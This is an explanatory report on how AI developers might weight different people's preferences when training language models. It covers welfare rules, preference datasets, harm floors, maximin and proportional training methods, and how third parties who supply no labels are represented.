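The last method measures gains against a common reference outcome that is equally bad for everyone, such as losing an afternoon's work. Suppose we set that loss at 10 units. Someone with a mild preference for a direct model would accept at most a 2% risk of the loss to get one, and someone with a strong preference for a cautious model would accept at most a 10% risk. Their gains are then 0.2 and 1. To use maximin, the developer would also need a zero point shared by everyone.

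This has the advantage of making the assumption about units easy to state and debate. But the assumption may be false, since giving up an afternoon costs a freelancer more than someone on a salary. To bound distortion, Gölz and colleagues make a similar but looser assumption that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which gives everyone's stake the same maximum.

A reference outcome or uncapped willingness to pay seems the best of the five for comparing stakes, because both at least allow one person's number to be much larger than another's. No dataset can confirm that people's units match. A developer can only check whether it would still choose the same model under reasonable changes to those units, as in Sen's method for uncertain comparisons.

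### Which records each rule needs

The table below lists what a developer must record to apply each rule. "Identity" means a code that links one person's answers to each other, not a name.

| Rule | Identity | Repeated comparisons by one person | Group membership | Intensity | Common units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count or Copeland rule | no | no | no | no | no |
| Vote with a threshold based on average stakes | no | no | no | averages only | yes |
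| Average welfare, inferred from labels | yes | yes | no | from choice noise | assumes equal noise |
| Average welfare, from stated gains | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stated gains with group weights | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sum after rescaling to 0–1 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nash product | yes | yes | no | yes | no, but a zero for each person |
| Maximin | yes | yes | no | yes | yes, and a common zero |

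If people state their gains in a common unit, the developer can add them up without knowing which gains belong to the same person. The last three rules use each person's total or range, so the developer has to know which answers came from the same person. Payments also require identities, because the developer has to know whom to charge.

Public datasets cover only part of this list. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) and describe it as the largest and most representative multilingual preference dataset with multi-turn conversations. PRISM (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2024) links people's backgrounds to their ratings of chatbot answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes two other datasets as part of a search for data in which different groups of annotators had judged the same items.

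| Dataset | Size | People per item | Groups | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | at least 10 for over 2,582 sets of answers | balanced samples from five countries | none, but written reasons for 44% of annotations |
| PRISM | 1,500 people, 8,011 conversations | 1 | detailed demographics | scores from 1 to 100 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons | 4 | crowdworkers and experts | five-point scale |
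| HelpSteer2 | not comparisons | combined scores only | none | combined scores only |
| CardinalPrefs | over 25,000 judgements | 5 labellers in total | none | stated willingness to pay |

Community Alignment comes closest to what Shirali and colleagues need, since it has many conversations per annotator and many annotators for some prompts. It would support a Copeland rule or an attempt to find types of annotator. But people with mild and strong preferences make the same click, so stakes could be estimated only from choice noise. PRISM's scores would support rescaling to 0–1, but *Whose Gold?* notes that no two participants rated the same item, so a developer can compare participants only through a model that generalises from one conversation to another. HelpSteer2 supports none of the rules that need annotators' identities, because its publishers combined the scores before releasing them.

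None of these datasets establishes common units. A developer could use PRISM's scores or MultiPref's five-point scale as they stand to maximise average welfare, but only by assuming that a point means the same to everyone.

### Answers that separate people

Recording who chose which answer is useless if the answers are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, both groups have to choose among those, and the labels don't show that they wanted different things. The same obstacle appears in Abreu and Matsushima's condition, where a rule can't respond to a difference between types unless some available choice separates them.

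Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each chose among four answers to 20 everyday prompts. Language models generated the answers, and the researchers curated three of the four to cover different values, such as tradition or self-expression. People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English matched the values of only 41% of people. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from one model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised security.

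Ordinary training methods could not learn these preferences even from PRISM, although its answers came from 21 models. The researchers got more varied answers by asking one model to write four that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment. A developer should therefore check how varied its answers are before it pays for more annotators.

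### Privacy

Each addition to the record makes it more revealing. Someone who regularly picks the reply that affirms their faith reveals their religion to the developer, even if the developer never asked about it. Demographic details make it easier to identify that person. If a dataset of 1,500 people recorded 75 countries, five age bands, two genders and six ethnic groups, there would be 4,500 possible combinations, and many people would have one that nobody else in the dataset shared. Proof of high stakes, such as a medical record, would be more sensitive still.

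A developer could limit this by collecting only the data each method needs. Shirali and colleagues' correction needs only pairs of labels from the same person, so a developer could give each annotator a fresh code after every two labels. Stated gains need no code if the developer adds them up directly. In both cases, the developer could no longer estimate individual reward models or detect someone who always exaggerates. Releasing only combined scores, as HelpSteer2 does, protects annotators better but stops anyone else from checking whose values the scores reflect. A developer could instead keep the linked records private and let outside researchers run specific analyses on them.

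### Types that no group records

Recording people's country, age and gender and giving each group a weight would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found people with every combination of the values they studied in each of the five countries, so weighting by country would mostly miss the differences between types. Pooling labels within a group also repeats the problem of the two populations on a smaller scale. If members of the group have different stakes, we can't infer its average welfare from their combined labels.

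A developer can infer annotators' types from their choices, without asking them to fill in a demographic form. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* does this by repeatedly estimating which hidden type each annotator probably belongs to and then training a model for each type. Shirali and colleagues caution that this approach is complex and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

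Small groups are the easiest to miss. In the second population above, the 6% who need directness decide which model is better, but a panel of ten people would include none of them 54% of the time. A method that allowed for only two types would also have to merge them with another group. The developer could recruit more of them if it knew who they were, and then reduce their weight to match their share of the population.

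Better records of who labelled what don't help affected parties who aren't annotators. The developer would have to estimate those parties' stakes separately, in the same units as everyone else's.

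## Training a model on the chosen weights

After choosing its welfare weights, a developer must find model parameters that implement them. Searching the parameters directly is awkward because one adjustment can change the answers to thousands of prompts, helping some people and hurting others. Wojtowicz and colleagues simplify the search by describing each model in terms of its effect on people's welfare.

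### The impact vector

Suppose the model chooses between two answers to each prompt. A *query*, $z$, is a prompt with its two answers. Numerical features, such as length or directness, describe each answer, and $\alpha_z$ is the first answer's features minus the second's. Person $i$'s type, $\theta_i$, lists the rate at which they value each feature. Their gain from the first answer over the second is $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i$, the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by its rate. The model has its own rates, $\gamma$, and gives the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\gamma)$.

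Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a person's welfare against a coin toss between the two answers, averaged over the queries the model will face:

$$U_i(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i)\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\gamma)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Since $\theta_i$ is the same for every query, we can take it outside the average:

$$U_i(\gamma)=\theta_i\cdot\psi(\gamma),\qquad \psi(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\gamma)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

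The model's *impact* is the vector $\psi$, which measures how far the model shifts the average answer along each feature, compared with tossing a coin. The impact is the same for everyone, but each person $i$ values it at their own rates $\theta_i$. Each person therefore values two models with the same impact equally, even if the models' parameters differ. The weighted total of everyone's values is $\bar\theta_w\cdot\psi$, where $\bar\theta_w=\sum_i w_i\theta_i$.

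For example, suppose half of a model's queries are about politics and half about medicine, and each can be answered directly or cautiously. On medicine, people's gains are the same as in the two-behaviour example. On politics, everybody has a stake of 0.1, and the mild people favour directness while the strong people favour caution. If the two features are directness on politics and directness on medicine, a mild person's rates are (0.1, 0.2), a strong person's are (−0.1, −1), and the population average is (0.02, −0.28).

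| Model | Impact | Mild person | Strong person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss on both subjects | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct on both | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.075 | −0.275 | −0.065 |
| Cautious on both | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.075 | 0.275 | 0.065 |
| Direct on politics, cautious on medicine | (0.25, −0.25) | −0.025 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Direct 60% of the time on both | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.015 | −0.055 | −0.013 |

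The feasible impacts fill a square, and with equal weights the best corner is the one that combines directness on politics with caution on medicine. The last row shows what RLHF would produce if everyone always chose their favourite answer and the model reproduced the label shares. That result would leave people worse off on average than a coin toss would.

### From an impact back to parameters

In general, the feasible impacts are all the vectors $\mathbb{E}_z[t_z\alpha_z]$ with each $t_z$ between −½ and ½. This set is convex. With a finite number of queries it also has flat sides, so maximising a weighted sum of welfare over it is a linear optimisation problem.

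A real model faces far more queries than it has features, so it can't set the probability for each query separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this limit does not reduce welfare. If some rule achieves an impact by setting every probability freely, a single $\gamma$ achieves the same impact exactly, or as closely as desired if the impact lies on the boundary. To find $\gamma$, the developer can treat the rule's probabilities as label shares and minimise the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The fitted model's probabilities may differ from the rule's on individual queries, but its impact is the same, because the loss is at a minimum only when the two impacts match.

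The model with the highest weighted welfare is easier to find, because its rates are $\bar\theta_w$ multiplied by a large number. In the example, a model with rates of (0.02, −0.28) is direct on 50.5% of political queries and 43% of medical ones, and achieves only 13% of the best average welfare. Multiplying the rates by ten raises this to 83%. Most of the remaining loss is on medicine, where the model is still direct on nearly 6% of queries and each direct answer loses a lot of welfare. The model is direct on only 55% of political queries, but this loses less welfare because people's gains there nearly cancel out.

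### Limits on harm

The best model in the table leaves each mild person 0.025 worse off than a coin toss would. A developer can forbid this by setting a floor $b_i$ on each person's welfare:

$$\max_{\psi}\;\bar\theta_w\cdot\psi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_i\cdot\psi\ge b_i\ \text{for every } i.$$

Each floor adds a linear constraint, so the problem stays linear. With a floor of 0 for everybody, the model is still direct on politics but becomes direct on a quarter of medical queries. Mild people then neither gain nor lose, strong people gain 0.1, and the average gain falls from 0.075 to 0.04.

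Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result also maximises a weighted sum with weights $w_i+\eta_i$, where the extra weight $\eta_i$ is positive only for people whose floor binds. Here the mild people's total weight rises from 0.6 to 2, so each of them counts 10/3 times as much as a strong person. At that ratio, directness and caution tie on medicine, so the model randomises there. The mild people's extra weight of 1.4 is also the rate at which average welfare falls as their floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.01 lowers average welfare by 0.014.

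Floors can be too high for any model to meet. In the example, no model gives everybody a welfare above about 0.017. Setting every floor at that maximum gives the maximin rule, and the model is then direct on 42% of medical queries. A developer could instead let each person lose up to a fixed fraction of their best possible welfare, or apply one floor to a group's average. Group floors are easier to meet but allow harm to some members if others gain enough. If the whole population counted as one group, a floor of 0 would permit the original loss of 0.025 for mild people.

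A softer constraint, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, allows a personal loss if the social gain is large enough. The person's loss times $1-g$ may not exceed the social gain times $g$, where $g$ is the public-spirit parameter. Moving from a coin toss to the best model gives a mild person a loss of 0.025 and raises average welfare by 0.075, so the constraint permits the move when $g$ is at least ¼.

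People can manipulate floors because floors depend on what people report. If the mild people claimed to gain only 0.05 from directness on politics, the developer would think it had to compensate them more on medicine. The model would then be direct on 37.5% of medical queries instead of 25%, and the mild people would end up 0.0125 above the coin-toss level.

### Tests on four sets of choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the framework on the same four sets of choices they used to measure the welfare lost under random dictatorship. These choices were about kidneys, donated food, chatbot answers and vehicle crashes. The researchers estimated each person's rates from that person's own choices, then calculated how every participant would fare under the highest-welfare model, RLHF, a random dictatorship and several harm floors. The chatbot data came from Community Alignment, with 2,387 annotators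 and 15 features derived from the text of the answers.

On the chatbot data, RLHF, the random dictatorship and the highest-welfare model all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Harm floors kept every annotator's losses within the chosen limit, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Almost all of this drop came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. These results are calculations about what models would do, and nobody trained a language model to meet the floors.

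To check whether people's utilities were linear in the features, the researchers also added a squared term for each feature. The last column below shows how much welfare a developer would lose by assuming linear utilities if the model with squared terms were correct.

| Choices about | Features | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squares | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
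| Kidneys | 5 | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| Donated food | 7 | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% |
| Vehicle crashes | 20 | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% |

The small losses ease the concern about curved utilities, but they don't measure harm from a feature that both versions leave out. The estimates for individuals are a bigger concern. The researchers split each person's choices in half and used each half to estimate how one person's participation affects another's welfare. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys, 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for vehicle crashes. A floor for a particular annotator may therefore protect preferences that the annotator doesn't have, except perhaps in the kidney data, where people answered hundreds of questions.

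### What linear utility excludes

"Linear" means linear in the chosen features, so the framework can handle someone who values a warning only on dangerous subjects if "warning on a dangerous subject" is one of those features. It can't handle differences that the features miss. If the features recorded directness but not subject, the model in the example would have to treat politics and medicine alike. Its best option would be caution on both, for an average of 0.065 instead of 0.075.

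The formula also averages over queries, so it leaves out concerns about the pattern of answers, which no feature of a single answer can capture. For example, someone might tolerate one misleading answer but lose all trust in a model after three, or might object to a model that is direct with one user and cautious with the next.

The results are exact only when training adjusts the rates on a fixed set of features. Fine-tuning usually changes a language model's internal features too, and Wojtowicz and colleagues consider their guarantees approximate in that case. The developer also has to know roughly what mix of queries the model will receive. If medical queries were much more common than expected, a model that met the mild people's floor during training would fall below it in use.

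### Maximin training

Other methods build a different welfare function into training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to improve results for whichever group it serves worst. The method infers the groups from people's labels, much like the hidden-type method described earlier, and learns a reward for each. This requires labels linked to annotators and a chosen number of groups. At each step of reinforcement learning, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

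In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short.

A larger test used the open model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators and judging the results. When the majority outnumbered the minority by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. Language models trained on this unbalanced data beat the original model 45–46% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 56–60% for maximin training. However, the maximin method appears to have learned its rewards from equal numbers of each group. Ordinary RLHF on equally balanced data scored 52–54% by the minority's standards, so much of the improvement may have come from balancing the data. The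 judging also used only 50 prompts, so chance alone could move each win rate by about seven points.

The method compares rewards learned separately for each group, so its choice depends on each reward's zero point, which preference labels don't determine. Group size doesn't affect the result, so a group of a few unusual annotators could determine the model's behaviour.

*MPO* (2025) also criticises maximin training as unstable and compute-intensive, since it requires several reward models and further reinforcement learning. It proposes combining models after training instead. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply maximin in another way, through harm floors. They maximise total welfare among the models that are best for the worst-off person, which avoids choosing a model that could be improved for somebody without making anyone else worse off.

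### Non-linear welfare through linear steps

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, cover a range of welfare functions between the plain sum and maximin. If $r_i$ is the reward for objective $i$ and $a_i$ is its weight, they use

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives a weighted sum, and lower values of $p$ favour whichever reward is lowest, with maximin as the limit. The paper's objectives are qualities such as harmlessness and humour, but a developer could use one reward for each type of stakeholder. The rewards must not be negative, so the developer again has to decide what counts as zero.

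The method sets a target for the welfare function and approaches it through a series of weighted sums. Each round compares the average rewards so far with the nearest point that meets the target, then puts more weight on the rewards that fall short. Suppose the target in the two-behaviour example is an average reward of at least 1/6 for each person. With equal weights on one mild and one strong person, the first round selects caution, giving rewards of (0, 1). The mild person falls short, so the second round puts all the weight on that person and selects directness. The next four rounds also select directness. The average rewards over the six rounds are then exactly (1/6, 1/6), the same as under the maximin lottery, which has an 83⅓% chance of directness.

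Each round takes little compute if the developer has already trained one policy for each reward. Under a KL penalty, the developer can then get the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards by raising each policy's probabilities to the power of its reward's weight, multiplying the results together, and rescaling. This requires no further training, even if the developer later changes $p$.

Xiong and Singh tested a seven-round version of their method on Llama-2 7B with existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With $p=0.5$ and harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, their method came closer to the target than three alternatives for all five sets of weights. Compared with maximin training, the lower of the two rewards was worse for harmlessness and humour (1.10 against 1.15) but better for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.03 against −0.14). Their method came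 closer to the target in seven of ten further tests with two groups that wanted different trade-offs.

A developer that can't settle on a welfare function could prepare several models. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each welfare function in a wide range. Someone still has to choose from the portfolio, but they can see what each policy would do before committing to a welfare function.

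### Population-proportional alignment

Instead of maximising a welfare function, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. They need only pooled labels. For each answer $y$, they find its worst result against any other answer,

$$u(y)=\min_{z\ne y}P(y\succ z).$$

Everyone who ranks $y$ first prefers it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed $u(y)$. The method gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $u(y)$.

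In the earlier colour example, red's worst result is 40% against blue, blue's is 60% against either rival, and green's is 0% against red. The method therefore chooses red 40% of the time and blue 60%, which matches people's first choices exactly. With more answers, the limits can be far above the true shares. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ answers, no method that uses only win rates can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share. They also show that a group with share $s$ can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+s)/2$ by misreporting, so 40% of people could raise it to at most 70%.

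The proportional method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under RLHF and Nash learning, at least one film that some people ranked first had no chance of being chosen. Under the proportional method, every such film got at least 49% of its proportional share on average, but the chosen films beat a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. An adjustable setting gradually shifts the method from proportional choice towards majority choice.

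Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on ordinary instructions produced smaller gains. Compared with DPO, the lowest share of proportional representation rose from 13% to 14% for groups that wanted different levels of expertise, and from 38% to 50% for groups that wanted different styles.

The table applies each method to the two-behaviour example, assuming that people always choose the behaviour they prefer and leaving out the KL penalty.

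| Method | What the developer needs | Chance of caution | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, using the impact vector | each person's rates, in common units | 100% | 0.40 |
| Linear steps with $p=0.5$, weighted by group size | a reward and a policy for each group, with common units and a common zero | 69% | 0.31 |
| Population-proportional alignment | pooled labels | 40% | 0.23 |
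| Maximin training | labels linked to annotators, with common units and a common zero | 17% | 0.17 |

Proportional alignment is the easiest method to collect data for because it ignores how much people care. For the same reason, it is poor at protecting a minority with a lot at stake, although it does this better than maximin.

### Weight for people who supply no labels

None of these methods gives affected parties any weight unless the developer deliberately adds them. The developer could do this by sampling them, asking other people to judge on their behalf, giving extra weight to annotators who are similar to them, or limiting the harm a model may do to them.

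**Representative sampling** has the most predictable error. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a developer samples people at random from everyone the model affects, the expected welfare loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. The sample size needed depends on how close the decision is. In the two-query example, a random sample of 100 would almost never favour directness on medicine. On politics, a sample of ten would favour the wrong behaviour about 17% of the time and tie another 20%, while a sample of 100 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. A larger sample doesn't help if some kinds of people can't be reached or refuse to take part.

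Proxies, such as patients' representatives or relatives, can speak for people a developer can't question. But if they all misjudge the stakes in the same way, adding more proxies won't correct the error. On medicine, caution has the higher average only if a strong person's stake is above 0.3. If the proxies all put it at 0.2 when it is really 1, the developer would train the direct model instead.

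Giving similar annotators extra weight works only if the pool includes suitable people. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, even with different weights on each query, reweighting can only produce preferences that lie between the most extreme ones in the pool. If every annotator has only a mild preference for caution on medicine, no weights will produce a strong one. If five of 100 annotators have a strong preference and the rest a mild one, the developer could give those five 40% of the total weight. But five people would then determine almost half of the objective, and the results would be about as precise as those from 28 equally weighted people.

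The developer can also calculate where extra weight would help. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a small increase in the weight on one annotator's labels for one query changes total welfare by the product of two numbers. One is the gap between the annotator's chance of choosing an answer and the model's, and the other is how much welfare changes when training pushes the model towards that answer. Ordinary RLHF makes these effects average to zero across the data, whereas the best weighting would make each effect zero. The calculation requires an estimate of everyone's preferences, including those of the affected parties, so the developer would still have to ask about them.

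Harm limits have an advantage when a developer underestimates how much affected parties have at stake. Suppose the developer estimates all the strong people's stakes at a fifth of their true size. It would then train a model that is direct on both subjects, leaving each strong person 0.275 below the coin-toss level. A floor of 0 prevents this, because dividing all of someone's stakes by five doesn't change which models leave them worse off than a coin toss. With the floor, the model is direct on 45% of medical queries and the strong people end up at the coin-toss level. But the floor fails if the developer misjudges the relative size of their stakes, for instance by overestimating how much they care about politics compared with medicine. A coin toss is also a weak standard for someone who would be better off if the model gave no medical advice, so affected parties may need a floor above 0.

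### What developers have said

Leading developers' published rules for their models deal more with whose instructions prevail than with whose welfare counts. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and generally rank those businesses' instructions above users'. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also distinguishes between Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider harm to third parties, including factors such as how likely and severe the harm is and how many people it would affect. This gives third parties some protection, but Claude has to judge in each case how much their interests count.

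In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how models should answer contested questions. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec and changed some of the Spec's wording where the two differed. OpenAI decided which changes to adopt, so participants had no fixed share of the decision.

Neither company's rules state numerical welfare weights, and no major developer appears to have published any. Yet training on pooled labels weights people's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the developer sets these weights when it decides who labels the data and how many labels each person supplies.
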